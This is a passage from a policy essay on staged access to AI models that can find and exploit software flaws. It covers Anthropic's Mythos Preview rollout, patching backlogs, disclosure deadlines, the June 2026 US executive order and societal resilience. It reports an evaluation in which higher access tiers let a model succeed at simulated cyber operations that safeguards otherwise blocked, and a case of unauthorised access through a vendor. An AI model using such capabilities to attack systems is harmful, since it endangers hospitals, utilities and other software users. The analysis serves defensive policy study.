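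Defenders can prepare in more general ways. Toner's list includes stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, building factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. A government could buy masks within a few months, but developing new kinds of drugs takes years.

Toner thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens has already started. She cites the safety documentation for Deep Research, released in early 2025, in which OpenAI described its models as close to providing such help. She recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, among other measures, but the new American screening rules don't take full effect until October 2027, more than two and a half years after that warning. To be equally useful, a restriction on biological capabilities would therefore have to last much longer than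 one on hacking, unless other measures stopped the attacks in the meantime.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of staged access so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic released its model Mythos Preview only to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's original announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

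Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. In its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

Wider access lets more defenders help but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. This was less serious than stealing the model's parameters, because Anthropic could still cut the group off.

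Competitors caught up quickly. By early June, OpenAI had announced its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. But GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model almost as good as Mythos Preview at building working attacks, came out in August, only two months after that forecast. Defenders therefore had about four months from the April announcement, and the partners that had started earlier had several weeks more.

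Partners used this time to find and verify at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 33,000 of the total were serious.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by October, based on data from 33 organisations. If each patch fixes one flaw, that is about 7% of the flaws. Even if every patch fixed a serious flaw, more than 70% of the serious ones were still unpatched.

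For open-source software, there are public counts from two dates. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the figures for May, and the November figures come from the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

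Over those 164 days, maintainers (the people who look after open-source programs, often as volunteers) received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no more arrived.

The backlog of real flaws is smaller because some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. If the same share of the unchecked reports were wrong, about 2,700 real flaws would remain, and fixing them would still take more than two years.

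VulnCheck, a security company, also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was getting patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to understand why. Anthropic had said in May that the number of fixes was low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had to respond, some patches were hard to detect, and too few people were available to do the work. By November, the first reason no longer applied to the earliest reports.

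A shortage of people is the most convincing explanation, because organisations that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and companies using a Claude tool to check their own software patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The model can help write patches, but people still have to check them.

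How much a partial repair helps depends on how an attack works. Suppose a network has five flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. The network is safe only if somebody has fixed all five. But if an attack requires three different flaws in sequence, fixing any one of them is enough to stop it. If fixes are independent, the chances are:

| Share of flaws fixed | All five separate ways in closed | Attack needing three flaws stopped |
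|---|---|---|
| 12% | Under 0.01% | 32% |
| 50% | 3% | 88% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.9% |

Maintainers have reached 12%, and patching at that level does almost nothing to protect a network with several separate ways in. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, a second check when people log in, and detailed records of activity. An intruder then has to get past more obstacles, which makes each patch more useful.

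The unpatched flaws have not led to a disaster so far. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had used. Attackers have historically used 5% to 6% of known flaws, according to Just Security. At that rate, they would have used more than 20 of the 442. But many of the 442 were catalogued recently, and the catalogue leaves out most unpatched flaws.

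Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws reported from January 2027 before it publishes them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait another 30 days, instead of 45, before publishing full technical details. The new deadlines allow 60 days in total for writing and installing a patch, down from 135, which was longer than a four-month buffer.

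The company's reason is that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret. That is a sensible reason to hurry, but a deadline doesn't increase the number of maintainers. If they can't fix a flaw in time, attackers will be able to learn about it from the publication while it is still open.

In October, Anthropic replaced the original programme with three levels of access. It tested them by giving its Opus 5.5 model 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt. With the basic level for defenders, the model succeeded four times, and with the level for professional testers, who may attack systems with the owner's permission, it succeeded 34 times. The levels let Anthropic admit many more defenders without giving all of them a tool for carrying out attacks. However, individual researchers can't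 get the middle level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest one.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government's main response to Mythos was an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It appears in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It combines a light restriction with help for defenders and a threat to attackers:

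- Developers may voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in the section on releasing frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing an AI model.
- Agencies must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools.
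- The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

National Law Review describes this as reserving enforcement for bad actors instead of burdening developers. The order creates no new crimes. It directs prosecutors to existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, which do little to deter hackers in countries that won't extradite them.

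The 30 days are also a poor substitute for an adaptation buffer. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, the order lets the government see a model earlier but gives everyone else no extra time. Even a full 30 days would be less than half of the 74 days in the worked example. The order also sets no minimum time between release to trusted partners and release to the public, although most of the repairs would happen in that period.

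Ten days after the order, the government went well beyond voluntary cooperation when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders had objected that other available models could already do what worried the government. If they were right, the shutdown delayed attackers very little and left defenders who relied on Fable 5 without it for almost three weeks.

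On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a wide release by 8 July. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The argument is plausible because OpenAI's chief executive said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. But although the government gained considerable power over releases, the delay lasted less than two weeks and gave defenders little time.

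Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Defenders can't plan around a buffer if they don't know when it starts or how long it will last.

### When word of a flaw gets out

Defenders may sometimes have almost no time to respond. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in software that most websites use, and news of it leaks just as the developers release a fix. Just Security points out that a model like Mythos Preview may be able to turn a flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours. Website owners might have only that long to install the fix.

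If a tenth of the remaining vulnerable sites installed the fix each day, 59% would still be vulnerable after five days and 4% after a month. Until the fix is installed, a site's owner could limit access and accept a small loss of service. A news site can do that for a few days, but a hospital can't close its patient records so easily.

Staged access would do little in such a case, because once people know that a serious flaw exists, attackers may be able to find it with models that are already public. The outcome would then depend on how quickly people installed the fix.

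### Adapting to what has already spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) study defences that reduce the damage from capabilities attackers already have. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, they distinguish adaptation, which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the resulting harm, from measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. They argue that adaptation will become more important as developers multiply, and note that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computation than GPT-3.

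"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could include agreements between countries to prosecute hackers, defence could include sharing information about new attacks, and remedy could include spare equipment and plans for quick repairs.

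Adaptation is broader than fixing software or building hospitals, because avoidance includes deterrence and control of the materials an attacker needs. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to know which work best. Remedy is the weakest of the three against mass killing, although spare hospital capacity could still save many people who are already ill.

They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting as new capabilities appear. This definition is useful because a defence can become outdated. A network that is safe from this year's models may not be safe from next year's, so its owner needs staff who can secure it again.

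Kapoor and Narayanan see greater resilience as a less restrictive alternative to controlling AI models. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better protected against hackers, whichever model they use, and against an ordinary software failure. Resilience also doesn't require a company or an official to decide who deserves the best models, the power that worries the Stimson Center. It still works after a leak like the one through Anthropic's vendor.

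But governments often don't pay for resilience until after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Even in climate policy, where the need to adapt is widely accepted, adaptation gets only about 27% of funding, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite.

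This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, but it also weakens the case for temporary restriction. If nobody pays for defences during the buffer, the restriction only postpones the attacks. The June order directs officials to check whether existing grant programmes have money for detecting software flaws with AI, but it provides no new funding. Just Security points out that many schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford modern defences or replace their old systems. A few more months would not help them much without money and staff.
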